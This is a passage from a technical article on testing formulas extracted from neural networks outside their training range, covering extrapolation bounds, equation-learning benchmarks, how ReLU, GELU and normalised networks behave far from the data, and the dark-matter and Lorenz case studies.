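| Highest degree | Tₙ(2) | Largest possible gap at x = 2 | Gap can't exceed 0.05 before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 0.07 | x = 1.73 |
| 3 | 26 | 0.26 | x = 1.31 |
| 5 | 362 | 3.62 | x = 1.11 |

If one of two quadratic laws matches the network exactly, no number of tests between x = 1 and x = 1.73 can refute the other.

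The bound is only an upper limit, so two laws may not differ noticeably however far out they are tested. For example, x and x + 0.01 differ by 0.01 everywhere. The bound also assumes that the laws agree throughout the fitting range, which agreement at the sampled points may not ensure. *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions* (2016) shows that a polynomial passing exactly through equally spaced points becomes exponentially more sensitive to small changes in the data as the number of points grows.

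Laws with a division have no such upper limit. Suppose two laws differ by 0.0001/(1.01 − x). The gap is at most 0.01 inside the range, but its size reaches 1 at x = 1.0101 and grows without bound closer to x = 1.01. A test just outside the range would separate these two laws.

For other functions, it helps to work out how the gap grows. The laws sin(x) and x − x³/6 differ by only 0.0003 at x = 0.5 but by 1.64 at x = 3. For small x the gap is roughly x⁵/120, so doubling x multiplies it by about 32. With a tolerance of 0.05, the test needs inputs above about x = 1.45 to distinguish the two laws.

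Testing a formula farther outside the fitting range doesn't always make it easier to distinguish from its rivals. Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026), in *ERBench*, a benchmark for equation discovery, point out that slightly noisy data can't distinguish x² from x² + log(x) when x is large. The logarithm adds 2.3 per cent at x = 10 but only 0.0007 per cent at x = 1,000. A network's outputs have no measurement noise, but they are rounded. At x = 100,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers near x² are 1,024 apart and the logarithm is 11.5, so rounding usually removes it altogether. Inputs near zero provide a better test. At x = 0.1, the two formulas give 0.01 and −2.29.

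Someone testing a law about a neural network can always run the network on inputs outside the fitting range, but for a law about the world, such inputs may not be available. In *Extrapolation and learning equations*, Martius and Lampert (2016) fitted formulas to the energy of one X-ray line for the elements with atomic numbers 10 to 91, and tested them on numbers 92 to 100. They list the formulas their method found at four levels of complexity. At atomic number 100, these formulas give between 111 and 115 thousand electronvolts, but at 200 they would give anything from 64 to 570 thousand. Measuring an element with atomic number 200 would settle the disagreement, but no such element is available.

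No single distance suits every pair of laws, so it makes sense to test at several, such as 1.1, 1.5, 2 and 4 on the rescaled axis, in both directions. If the law contains a logarithm or a division, it also makes sense to test near zero. The results should list the error at each distance separately, because the farthest inputs often dominate an average.

### What researchers do in practice

Most experience with out-of-range tests comes from equation learning, where researchers build systems that turn data into formulas and compare these systems on problems with known answers. The errors they report are therefore nearly always law-world errors.

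Martius and Lampert did much to establish the practice of testing learned formulas outside the fitting range. Their system, EQL, is a network whose units compute operations such as sine, cosine and multiplication, so a person can read a formula off the trained weights. For a simulated pendulum, they trained on angles and speeds between −2 and 2, then tested in a near region that extended to 3 and a far region that extended to 4. An ordinary MLP had a root-mean-square error of 0.014 inside the training range, 0.150 in the near region and 0.364 in the far region. EQL's errors were 0.010, 0.012 and 0.016. They also tested extrapolation on recordings of a real double pendulum. The training recording covered only some of the possible positions, and the test recording showed both arms spinning in full circles. EQL's error on the spins was 0.0003, compared with 0.58 for the MLP.

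Later researchers define "outside" in very different ways. *UniSymNet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the training interval to twice its length for testing. *Complex Equation Learner* (Garmaev, Gauché and Fink, 2026) trains on values between −2 and 2 and tests only on absolute values between 2 and 4. *Exhaustive Canonical Skeletons Generation* (2026) trains on the middle 90 per cent of a single dataset and tests extrapolation on the bottom and top 5 per cent. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (De Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition with training inputs between −15 and 15 and test inputs between 15 and 40. *Neural-Guided Symbolic Regression with Asymptotic Constraints* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2019) fits formulas to five points between 1.2 and 2.8 and tests them on five between 5 and 9.

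The Chebyshev bound makes these choices comparable. The table gives the farthest test input, with the training range rescaled to [−1, 1], and the most that a gap between two degree-5 laws could have grown at that input.

| Benchmark | Farthest test input | Largest growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| *Exhaustive Canonical Skeletons Generation* (if the data are evenly spread) | 1.11 | 5 times |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | 2 | 362 times |
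| Garmaev and colleagues | 2 | 362 times |
| De Franca and colleagues | 2.67 | 1,792 times |
| Li and colleagues, 2019 | 8.75 | 807,000 times |

A good extrapolation score from the first row and one from the last are hardly the same kind of evidence.

The shape of the test region matters as well as its size. The UniSymNet paper defines a test interval that contains the training range, so with one evenly sampled input, about half of the test points are in range and dilute the errors of the other half. Garmaev and colleagues avoid this, but when a problem has two inputs, they take both out of range at once. Their test points cover only a third of the area between the training square and the edge of the test region, and leave out every point where one input is too large and the other is in range.

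Sahoo, Lampert and Martius (2018), in *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control*, train on inputs between −1 and 1 and test on the rest of the region between −2 and 2, including points where only some inputs are outside the training range. With two inputs, this outer region is 3 times as large as the training region, and with four it is 15 times as large. With ten it would be 1,023 times as large, so a fixed number of samples would cover it very thinly.

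### Does a low error outside the range mean the formula is right?

Garmaev and colleagues argue that low extrapolation error is a practical proxy for having found the true formula or an algebraic rearrangement of it. They reason that a flexible function can fit the training data closely without having the right form, but will usually be inaccurate outside the training range. In one of their tests, on 2.48x² + 1.92x − 0.68, an equation learner based on the one by Sahoo and colleagues had a mean squared error of 0.11 inside the range and 130 outside it. PySR's error stayed below 10⁻¹³ in both.

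The proxy fails when the test region is too near for the wrong formula to show itself. One of Martius and Lampert's test problems, which they call F-2, contains the term

(x₂/3) · cos(2πx₁ + π/4)

EQL returned two other terms in its place, which combine to

0.82 sin(0.41x₂) · cos(2πx₁ + π/4)

The formula learned in Martius and Lampert's experiment in effect replaced the factor x₂/3 with a slow sine wave. All training inputs were between −1 and 1, and the far test region ended at 2, where the two factors differ by only 0.07. The whole formula's average error in that region was 0.026, against 0.49 for an MLP, so by the usual standard it extrapolates very well. But at x₂ = 7.66 the true factor is 2.55 and the learned one is zero. Martius and Lampert noticed the substitution because they read the formula, and they remark that the sine wave is a good approximation between −2 and 2.

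The same test did reveal a wrong formula on another problem, F-3. Nine out of ten runs ended in an approximation, and the average error rose from 0.01 inside the range to 0.047 in the near region and 0.35 in the far region. One of these formulas has 0.61x₁(cos(2.36x₁) + 0.71) in place of sin(πx₁)/3. The two terms are almost equal between −1 and 1, but at x₁ = 2 the substitute is 0.88 and the correct term is zero.

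A wrong formula can also get a low error because the true function is dull outside the range. Morales and Sheppard (2025), in *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression*, compared seven methods on 13 problems and tested the resulting formulas out to twice the range. One of the problems was

x₀⁴/(x₀⁴ + 1) + x₁⁴/(x₁⁴ + 1)

with both inputs between −5 and 5. In one run, a method called TaylorGP returned the formula "2". At the origin this is wrong by 2. But when both inputs are between 5 and 10 in size, the true value is never below 1.996, and the mean squared error of "2" is about one millionth.

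The test by Garmaev and colleagues has a milder version of this problem. Several of their formulas have a pole, a point where the denominator is zero, and they kept all the poles out of the test region. For example, (0.53 − 2.94x)/(2.32x + 1.80) has a pole at x = −0.78. Near the pole, its values reach 100 in size, where the researchers cut them off, while in the test region they stay between −2.3 and −0.8. The out-of-range test was easier for this formula, with PySR's mean squared error falling from 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ inside the range to 1.7 × 10⁻¹² outside.

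A law can omit a term and still score well if another term is much larger. Another of Morales and Sheppard's problems is 0.61x₀x₁ plus a sine wave of amplitude 1.1. When both inputs are between 5 and 10 in size, the product term is between 15 and 61 in size, and a law that leaves out the sine wave still gets an R² of 0.9995. The competition that de Franca and colleagues describe happened to avoid this problem. Its formula was erf(0.22x) + 0.17 sin(5.5x), where erf is a smooth S-shaped curve that levels off at 1. Leaving out the sine wave gives an R² of about 0.98 in the training range, where the S-curve accounts for most of the variation. In the test region the S-curve is flat and only the sine wave still varies, so the R² drops to about zero. Fall and Gaba (2026) report in *Data-derived extrapolation priors for post-hoc Pareto reranking in symbolic regression* that most entries scored below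 zero, which is worse than always predicting the average.

The proxy can also fail in the other direction, because a formula of the right shape may have a high error outside the range. Morales and Sheppard's own method recovered the shape of 0.15e^(1.5x₀) + 0.5 cos(3x₁) in all ten runs, yet its mean squared error outside the range was 10.28, ten million times the error of "2" on the other problem. At x₀ = 10 the exponential term is about 490,000, and changing the 1.5 to 1.5001 moves it by 490. An error of 10.28 is excellent on that scale, so comparing raw errors between problems tells us very little.

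Kahlmeyer and colleagues therefore prefer to score whether a method recovers the known formula. This is sensible for comparing search methods, but definitions of recovery can be loose. In the UniSymNet paper, a formula counts as a solution if it differs from the true one only by an added constant or a constant factor. In the 2019 paper by Li and colleagues, for example, the true formula was 1/x + x² − x + 1, and one method returned 1/x + x² − x. This would count as a solution under the UniSymNet definition, although it is wrong by 1 everywhere. If it were tested as an extracted law, with its constants fixed, it would fail on every input at any tolerance below 1.

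*Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (2026) uses a stricter numerical definition of recovery. A formula counts as recovered only if, after its constants are refitted, it matches the reference on the training data, new data from the same range, out-of-range data and a further set of extrapolation points. This is a good test of a formula's shape, but the tester should also run an extracted law with its original constants.

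A trained network usually has no short true formula, so a tester can't score a law on whether it recovers one and has to rely on the law's errors in several regions. The tester also has to measure those errors against the right reference, either the network or the true function, because a law that closely matches the true function far outside the fitting range may describe the network poorly. This is particularly likely with a ReLU network, a common type whose output follows straight lines far from the data.

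### When out-of-range data stop being a test

It is tempting to use out-of-range data for choosing the formula as well as for testing it, because the data inside the range often can't decide. Fall and Gaba give an example in which PySR had 50 noisy points from a quadratic curve, with x between −2 and 2. The list it returned contained no quadratic, but it did contain these two formulas:

| Formula | R² from −2 to 2 | R² from 3 to 5 |
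|---|---|---|
| exp(x − 2.146) − 1.808 | 0.82 | −43.1 |
| sin(0.167x + 0.608) · (x − 3.148) | 0.98 | 0.48 |

Fall and Gaba call the first formula a Pareto impostor, meaning a formula that nearly ties with another on the Pareto front inside the range but does far worse outside it. The tie is not very close here, since the exponential's loss is seven times as large. They say PySR selected the exponential by default, but the default rule in PySR's documentation excludes formulas with more than 1.5 times the lowest loss, so the run probably used another setting. The problem does occur elsewhere, though. In 100 runs on SRBench, a standard collection of test problems, 49 of the lists of formulas contained both one with an out-of-range R² below −10 and one with an R² above 0.5.

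Sahoo and colleagues' method produces over a hundred candidate formulas. To deal with this problem, they chose among the candidates using 40 out-of-range points for which they knew the right answers. On one randomly generated formula, the median error outside the range fell from 0.27 to 0.02, and on another from 0.14 to 0.04. They report that without such points, their system couldn't identify the right formula in most cases.

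This is a sound way to find a formula, but the out-of-range data between 1 and 2 are now contaminated, because they helped to choose the formula and can no longer test it independently. With over a hundred candidates, a wrong one may fit the 40 points by luck. Fresh points from the same region would expose such a formula, but not one that fits the whole region and fails beyond it, as the slow sine wave did.

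A test can be contaminated even if the search uses no correct outputs from the test region. During training, Sahoo and colleagues sampled unlabelled inputs from that region and penalised any formula whose output there exceeded 10 in absolute value. They also set the weights in their selection rule by counting how many equations each setting got right on the same problems they report. The 2019 method by Li and colleagues uses the true formula's leading powers, which describe how it grows or shrinks as x approaches zero and infinity. Physicists often know these in advance, so giving them to the search is reasonable, but a good score for x between 5 and 9 is then partly due to that information. With networks, simply plotting the output over a wide range before deciding which operators the search may use can contaminate the test.

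A three-way split avoids the problem:

1. **Fitting inputs** come from inside the fitting range. Use them to run the search and produce the Pareto front.
2. **Selection inputs** come from just outside it. Use them to choose a formula, adjust its constants and settle the tolerance.
3. **Test inputs** come from farther out, or from another kind of out-of-range input altogether. Don't run the network on them until the law is final, and don't change the law afterwards.

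If the fitting range runs from −1 to 1, the selection inputs could lie between 1 and 1.5 in absolute value and the test inputs between 1.5 and 4. The two regions must not overlap. Martius and Lampert's near and far regions don't meet this requirement, because the far region contains the near one. With two inputs, the near region makes up 42 per cent of the far region. The test inputs should also lie inside the law's stated domain, since a failure outside it wouldn't refute the law.

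It helps if someone other than the law's author holds the test inputs. The organisers of the 2022 competition didn't tell entrants which datasets they would use, and Kahlmeyer and colleagues keep their test formulas secret.

Fall and Gaba try to choose a formula without selection inputs. Their method fits a small quadratic curve to the data near each end of the range and favours formulas whose slope and curvature match it there. On problems designed to produce impostors, the share of runs with an out-of-range R² above 0.5 rose from 14 to 34 per cent. On SRBench it stayed at 60 per cent, the same as with PySR's own choice. Data near the edges of the range can therefore sometimes help in choosing a formula, but they do not replace testing on out-of-range inputs when that is possible.

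If the law fails on the test inputs and its author revises it, those inputs become selection inputs and the new version needs a new test. For a network, this means running it again on inputs that are farther outside the fitting range or in a new combination. For the X-ray formulas, elements 92 to 100 can be used for only one test.

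## How neural networks behave outside their training range

A tester can often predict from the network's architecture alone how a law will fail far outside the training data. For example, a ReLU network's output eventually becomes linear as the input moves away from the training data in any direction, so a law such as x² will stop matching the network far enough out.

Each unit in a ReLU network adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then applies the ReLU function, max(0, z), to the sum. With a single input x, a unit in the first layer computes max(0, wx + b), and its graph is two straight lines that meet in a kink at x = −b/w. A weighted sum of a hundred such units has at most a hundred kinks, and its graph continues as a straight line beyond the last one.

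Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, cover the general case, with many inputs and layers. Every unit is either on or off. Within a region where the on-off pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so it is affine (a linear function plus a constant). There are finitely many patterns, and the regions are convex, so a straight path can't leave one and come back. A ray therefore crosses finitely many regions and stays in the last one, where the output is exactly at + b, with t the distance along the ray and a and b constants.

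This holds for any weights, including those of an untrained network, but only if the network is made entirely of weighted sums, ReLUs and a few similar operations. It also doesn't establish where the last region starts, which could be a million times farther out than the data.

### How soon the line becomes straight

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove a theorem about the distance. Take a direction v from the origin and a step h > 0. As t grows,

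f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → βᵥh

where βᵥ is a constant slope that depends on the direction and the training data. For the average slope over the step to be within ε of βᵥ, t has to be at most of order 1/ε. Halving the permitted error in the slope means going about twice as far, at worst.

The theorem applies to a two-layer ReLU network trained with squared loss in the neural tangent kernel regime. In this regime, the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights of a certain scale, and learns by gradient descent in infinitely small steps. The trained function is then simple enough to analyse, because its predictions are the same as those of kernel regression, which combines the training answers according to how similar each training input is to the new one.

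Neither the theorem nor the argument about regions implies the other. An infinitely wide network may have infinitely many kinks, and so no last one. The theorem assumes infinite width, so it doesn't strictly apply to any network that a person can build. For real networks, Xu and colleagues rely on experiments in which they fitted straight lines to predictions outside the training range and always got an R² above 0.99. This is fairly weak evidence that the predictions are linear, because the function x² also gets an R² of 0.993 against the best straight line on any stretch from a to 2a. A better test is to measure the network's slope at several distances and see whether it still changes.

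### A network fitted to x²

Suppose a network learns x² from examples between −1 and 4, fits them perfectly, and continues along the tangent at 4. The slope there is 8 and the value is 16, so beyond 4 the network computes 8x − 16. Symbolic regression on its outputs inside the training range returns x².

| x | Law, x² | Network, 8x − 16 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 17.64 | 17.6 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 25 | 24 | 1 |
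| 10 | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 20 | 400 | 144 | 256 |

At x = 10, the law x² still describes the world exactly, but it differs from the network's output by 36. Above x = 4 the gap is (x − 4)², so with a tolerance of 0.05 the law fails to describe the network from about x = 4.22. A better description of this network would be x² up to 4 and 8x − 16 beyond it, although the second part would be useless to anyone interested in the world.

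No real ReLU network fits x² perfectly, because a chain of straight pieces can't follow a curve. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a network of ten units on x² over the same range and measured errors of up to 0.270 inside it. Ten units in one layer give at most eleven straight pieces, and eleven equal pieces in the best positions would reduce the largest error to 0.026, so training evidently placed them much less well. More training data improves the placement. In another experiment, on x² between −3 and 3, the researchers kept the network's width fixed and increased the number of training points from 5 to 150. The number of kinks in use rose only from 10 to 12, but the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly because the kinks moved to better places.

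So the law x² can fail inside the training range too, if the tolerance is 0.05 and the network is small.

### Which laws must fail

Here is the general argument against a law that covers an entire ray:

1. Beyond some point on the ray, a ReLU network's output is exactly at + b.
2. A law that agrees with the network on the whole ray must therefore stay within the tolerance of the line at + b from that point on.
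3. Laws such as x², eˣ, √x and log x move arbitrarily far from every straight line.

These laws must therefore fail however large the tolerance is. The oscillating law sin(x) never settles on a straight line, but it always stays within 1 of zero, so it is certain to fail only at tolerances below 1.

The argument still allows a network to match affine laws and |x|, which is straight on both sides of its kink. It also allows a match at large inputs for laws that level off, such as 3/r², which approaches the line 0, and 1 − 1/r, which approaches the line 1. In each case a match is possible but not guaranteed, because the network still has to end on the right line.

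The network in the earlier 3/r² example was fitted between r = 0.5 and r = 5. If it continues along the tangent at each end, its slope beyond r = 5 is −0.048, so its output falls to zero at r = 7.5 and then turns negative, as if the attraction had become a repulsion. At r = 10 the network gives −0.12 and the law gives 0.03. With a tolerance of 0.05, the law already fails at about r = 7.4. The gap is much larger at short distances. At r = 0.2 the network gives 26.4 and the law gives 75.

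*A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) tests neural networks outside their training range on a curve of soil settlement under a load. The curve rises quickly and then levels off. The networks were trained on the first two years and fitted them to within about 3 mm. Over the period up to year 10, the ReLU network had an error of 104 mm because its prediction kept rising in a straight line. Networks with tanh or sigmoid units, which level off, had an error of 32 mm because their predictions levelled off too early.

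A law about a network needs a stated domain. The claim that a ReLU network computes x² for all x must be false, because ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so a failure at x = 10 only confirms what the architecture already implied. Testing is needed to settle the narrower claim that the network stays within 0.3 of x² between −1 and 4.

### Other kinds of unit

Many transformers use GELUs instead of ReLUs. A GELU is a smoothed ReLU whose output is close to zero for large negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. You might therefore expect a GELU network to level off on one side and keep growing on the other.

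Rocha and colleagues found that the output of a GELU network usually grows on both sides of the training range. They trained a network of 64 GELU units on x² between −3 and 3. The 34 units with positive input weights grew to the right, and the 30 with negative input weights grew to the left. Far from the training range, the network's slope was 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. Across a range of widths, 14 out of 15 networks grew on both sides. The argument above therefore works for GELU networks with a small change, since they approach a straight line without reaching it.

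Sigmoid and tanh units level off in both directions, so networks made of them do too. The sigmoid network that Rocha and colleagues trained on x² flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the training data stopped at 9. Any law that grows without limit, even a sloped straight line, must eventually diverge from the output of such a network.

The predictions of large networks with many inputs often level off too. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data, and that this constant is often close to the best guess without seeing the input. Rocha and colleagues accept this finding and limit their own claim about growing errors to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation.

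### Does a model have to be exact to extrapolate?

Rocha and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion from these cases. They think a model generalises outside its training data only if what it computes is "structurally equivalent" to the process that generated the data. Roughly, its parts and operations must correspond to those of the process on every permitted input, so that the two agree by construction rather than because someone tuned one to match the other. If the data come from squaring, the formula x² meets this condition, but a chain of straight line segments doesn't, however small its error.

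Their best evidence is that ReLU networks succeed where the criterion allows it. A ReLU network can represent |x| exactly, and after training on an interval that contains the kink, it extrapolates with almost no error. The training data must also show the whole pattern. A network could represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but it won't continue it correctly after training on three. Xu and colleagues prove something similar for linear functions, which networks in their setting learn correctly everywhere if the training data cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when one input never varied or was always positive.

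In *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026) report the evidence that fits the criterion least well. They trained models on one side of a phase transition and tested them on the other. For a magnet, the training data came from above the critical temperature, where the energy curve has one minimum, and the models had to predict the two minima that appear below that temperature. Polynomials could represent the true function exactly for only one of the five systems, yet they recovered the main features of all five. The table gives the mean squared error in the new phase, divided by the variance of the true values.

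| System | Polynomial | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet (exact polynomial) | 0.048 | 0.20 |
| Superconductor measurements | 0.038 | 0.11 |
| Electron in a vibrating lattice | 0.0033 | 0.30 |
| Two-component mixture | 0.0014 | 0.32 |
| Fluid heated from below | 0.032 | 0.018 |

The polynomial's largest error is on the magnet, the only system it could have represented exactly. The MLP performs best on the fluid because the temperature profile in the phase it had to predict doesn't depend on the strength of the heating, and an MLP of tanh units levels off anyway. It still located the transition less accurately than the polynomial, with an error of 10.8 per cent against 5.0.

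Rocha and colleagues could reply that these polynomials aren't exact and that their errors grow with distance, as Wei and colleagues report. Rocha and colleagues say that their criterion is not a theorem, and that refuting it would take a fitted model that agrees exactly with a process that isn't piecewise linear, even on adversarially chosen inputs. This reply would save the criterion but make it less interesting, because it is hardly surprising that only exact models extrapolate exactly. A tester who has set a tolerance needs to know whether the error stays below it throughout the stated domain, and an approximation can meet that requirement.

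Some networks extrapolate almost exactly. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds shortest routes by repeatedly updating each place's distance. It adds each neighbour's distance to the length of the road from that neighbour, then takes the smallest sum. Xu and colleagues observed that a network that takes the minimum over neighbours extrapolates well on this task, while one that sums the neighbours' messages does not. With the minimum built in, the MLP only has to learn addition, which is linear.

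Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, prove that a network trained in a particular way is guaranteed to extrapolate. They train it on a small set of specially chosen graphs and penalise every non-zero weight. If the training loss is within a sufficiently small ε of its minimum, the network carries out a fixed number of Bellman–Ford steps on a graph of any size, with a relative error proportional to ε. A law about such a network can therefore hold for graphs far larger than those in the training data.

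Rocha and colleagues see cases like this as support for their view, since a person put the right structure into the network. They have a point. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a network to predict the motion of bodies under gravity, and it extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances. Giving it the inverse-square term, already calculated, as an input helped it extrapolate better but left little of the force law for it to discover.

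### An explanation from physical laws

Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) observe in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that physical laws often work far outside the range of the data they were based on. They describe functions by the differential equations those functions satisfy. For example, a sine wave satisfies y″ = −y, and an exponential satisfies y′ = y. They argue that a model extrapolates well if its building blocks satisfy sufficiently different kinds of equation, a property they call structural variability. Ordinary networks lack this property because they repeat the same function.

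If a model's building blocks lack variability, some smooth function fits the data closely yet lies arbitrarily far from every function the model can produce. Networks with tanh or sigmoid units approach constants exponentially fast outside the training range. Combining subnetworks of different depths, as a remedy, reduced the mean squared error outside the range from 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine wave and from 0.218 to 0.149 on a quadratic, but raised it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 on a tanh function.

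The result about constants is sound but doesn't cover ReLU or GELU networks. The result about variability has bigger problems. Its proof measures the misfit over an interval that contains the data, so the function with the large misfit could have a tall spike between two data points, which has nothing to do with extrapolation. The proof also requires all the building blocks to satisfy one linear differential equation with constant coefficients. Polynomials up to degree 5 do, because their sixth derivative is zero, but no such equation holds for tanh(wx) at every value of w. As proved, the result applies to the polynomials that extrapolated well for Wei and colleagues, but not to the networks it is supposed to explain.

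The experiment's worse result on tanh suggests that the remedy works for only some functions. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with other activation functions. Their networks extrapolated well when the activation function resembled the target function, as when networks with tanh activations learned a tanh curve.

### What "range" means for a transformer

A transformer's inputs are usually tokens, such as words or numerals, and it looks up a learned list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. If the token 64 never appeared in training, its embedding is still random, even if 63 appeared thousands of times. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) reports that a standard transformer failed completely at counting with unseen number tokens, but versions that used continuous values or fixed random embeddings succeeded. The stated domain of a law about a standard transformer should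 therefore list the tokens it covers, since "numbers up to 100" may include some that the network never learned.

*xVal* (2023) presents a transformer that takes numbers as continuous values, which preserves their order and spacing. But the default version responds mainly to values around 1, so values of very different sizes can still cause problems.

Neural networks can also fail on inputs longer than those they were trained on. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) compares two transformers on sequences of swaps, one that applies the same layer repeatedly and one with seven separate layers. Both answered every held-out question correctly at the training lengths. The table shows how often each was entirely right on longer sequences.

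| Number of swaps | Repeated layer | Seven layers |
|---|---|---|
| 11–19 | 90.6% | 28.1% |
| 20–40 | 4.6% | 0.0% |

Between 40 and 80 swaps, the repeated layer no longer had an advantage. The rule "carry out each swap in order" fits both networks perfectly at the training lengths but fits neither at 30 swaps. A bigger model or more examples may not help. According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), these often don't determine whether a transformer can handle longer inputs.

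Layer normalisation in a transformer removes the overall scale of a list of activations by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. It turns both (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) into (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Farther out along any ray, the normalised activations approach fixed values, and so does everything that the network computes from them alone.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, study how layer normalisation affects extrapolation in fully connected networks. In their experiments, an ordinary ReLU network continued the trend at the edge of the data, while networks with one layer normalisation levelled off, regardless of where it was placed. They also prove that the expected output of an infinitely wide, fully trained network with layer normalisation stays within a bound that depends on the training data. Normalisation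 doesn't provide such a bound without training. The output is bounded for any one set of weights, but other weights that fit the same data equally well can make the bound arbitrarily large.

In many transformers, each MLP reads only normalised activations. A tester who feeds one of these MLPs an input vector a hundred times longer than normal will see the straight-line behaviour of a ReLU or GELU network, but no text could produce that input. Activations can still point in a new direction, so for a law about such an MLP, it makes more sense to measure how far out of range an input is by its angle to the nearest saved activation.

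## Laws that extrapolate better than their networks

Outside their training data, neural networks often extrapolate linearly even when the true relationship is curved, so a formula extracted from a network can predict better than the network itself. The claim that this happens in practice comes largely from an experiment on dark matter by Cranmer and colleagues.

### The dark-matter experiment

Dark matter makes up about 85 per cent of the matter in the universe and gathers in clumps called halos. Cranmer and colleagues took 215,854 halos from a simulation and trained a graph network on their masses, positions and velocities. The network had an edge model and a node model, as in the particle example, and had to predict each halo's overdensity δ, which compares the density of matter around the halo with the average density. A δ of 0 means average density, and a δ of 1 twice the average.

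Symbolic regression on the two parts of the network gave this formula for halo i:

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ)

eᵢ = the sum over neighbours j of (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

Mᵢ and Mⱼ are the masses of the halo and its neighbour, rᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and C₁ to C₇ are fitted constants. Because C₇ is about 20, the second line counts neighbours well inside a certain distance in full, and a neighbour at 1.5 times that distance less than a thousandth as much. In effect, the formula adds up the nearby mass. Its mean absolute error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

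To test extrapolation, the researchers set aside every halo with δ above 1, a fifth of the data. They trained a new network on the rest, extracted a formula of the same form, and refitted its constants to the true values for the training halos. These are the mean absolute errors:

| | Training halos (δ up to 1) | Held-out halos (δ above 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

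The network is more accurate than the formula on the training halos but less accurate on the held-out ones. Its error more than doubles on the held-out halos, while the formula's rises by a tenth. The network still has the lower error over all the halos, 0.079 against 0.083, because the held-out group is small.

(The 0.083 is a little odd. The same formula, refitted to all the halos, had an error of 0.0882, and a refit to all the data should do no worse on all the data. Perhaps the researchers measured the two errors on different subsets, or the refit minimised something other than the mean absolute error. Differences of about 0.005 between these figures probably don't mean much.)

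### How far the law must be from the network

The published figures don't include the law-network error, but the triangle inequality puts a lower limit on it. With f for the network's output, g for the law's and t for the true value, it gives

mean |g − f| ≥ mean |f − t| − mean |g − t|

On the held-out halos, the law and the network must therefore differ by at least 0.142 − 0.0892 = 0.0528 on average. On the training halos, where the network has the smaller error, they differ by at least 0.0811 − 0.0634 = 0.0177 on average.

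The law's accuracy in predicting the true values therefore proves that its outputs differ from the network's. Cranmer and colleagues describe their method's formula as "equivalent to the trained GN" (graph network). If equivalence means an average gap of no more than 0.05, the formula and the network can't be equivalent on the dense halos.

The difference between the two errors gives a lower limit on the average gap between the law's and the network's predictions, and their sum gives an upper limit. The gap is between 0.018 and 0.145 on the training halos and between 0.053 and 0.231 on the held-out ones. These ranges overlap, so the published errors don't prove that the law matches the network less closely outside the training range than inside it. Running both on the same halos and subtracting their predictions would show whether it does.

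### Choosing test halos by their answers

Cranmer and colleagues chose the held-out halos by their true δ, not by their inputs. Two halos in nearly identical surroundings might have a δ of 0.95 and 1.05, and only the second would be held out. Some of the held-out halos may therefore have ordinary inputs.

This way of splitting the data puts a flexible network at a disadvantage. Suppose that halos with the same inputs have values of δ spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.2. The training data contain only those up to 1, so the best prediction in training is 0.95. A network that has learned this will miss the held-out halos by 0.15 on average. A formula is less flexible, and if the rest of the data keep its prediction at 1.05, it will miss them by only 0.06 on average. The formula has the smaller error even though neither model has extrapolated to a new input.

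The fitted constants are consistent with this explanation. Including the dense halos in the refit changes none of the seven constants by more than about 5 per cent, so the cut at δ = 1 barely changes the formula. To find out how much the split matters, someone could instead choose the held-out halos by the value of an input, such as the total mass within a fixed distance, and repeat the comparison.

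### The Lorenz experiment

Tan and colleagues report a second case, on the Lorenz system. Its three equations give the rates at which x, y and z change:

- x′ = 10(y − x)
- y′ = x(28 − z) − y
- z′ = xy − 2.7z

They computed a single trajectory of 160,000 steps and used a random linear map to turn its three coordinates into ten. They trained a network on the first half of the trajectory. The network compresses the ten numbers to three, predicts with an MLP how fast those three are changing, and expands the result back to ten. PySR then fitted one formula to each of the MLP's three outputs.

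On the second half of the trajectory, the mean squared error of the predicted rates was 8.18 for the network and 15.65 with the formulas in place of the MLP. Both errors are tiny compared with the variance of the true rates, 8,631, but the network's was about half as large. When the researchers ran both models forward from random starting points, however, the formulas predicted the positions better across 200 trajectories.

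The formulas extrapolate better than the network, but they are not the Lorenz equations. One of them contains the term −0.01x₁x₂², where x₁ and x₂ are two of the network's three coordinates. The Lorenz equations never multiply more than two variables together, and a linear change of coordinates, with or without added constants, can't produce a product of three. The term is therefore wrong in any coordinates this network could have used. It comes from the factor 0.01x₂² − 16.31, which changes sign at x₂ ≈ 40, so the error could become serious when x₂ is large enough.

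### Trajectory error in a chaotic system

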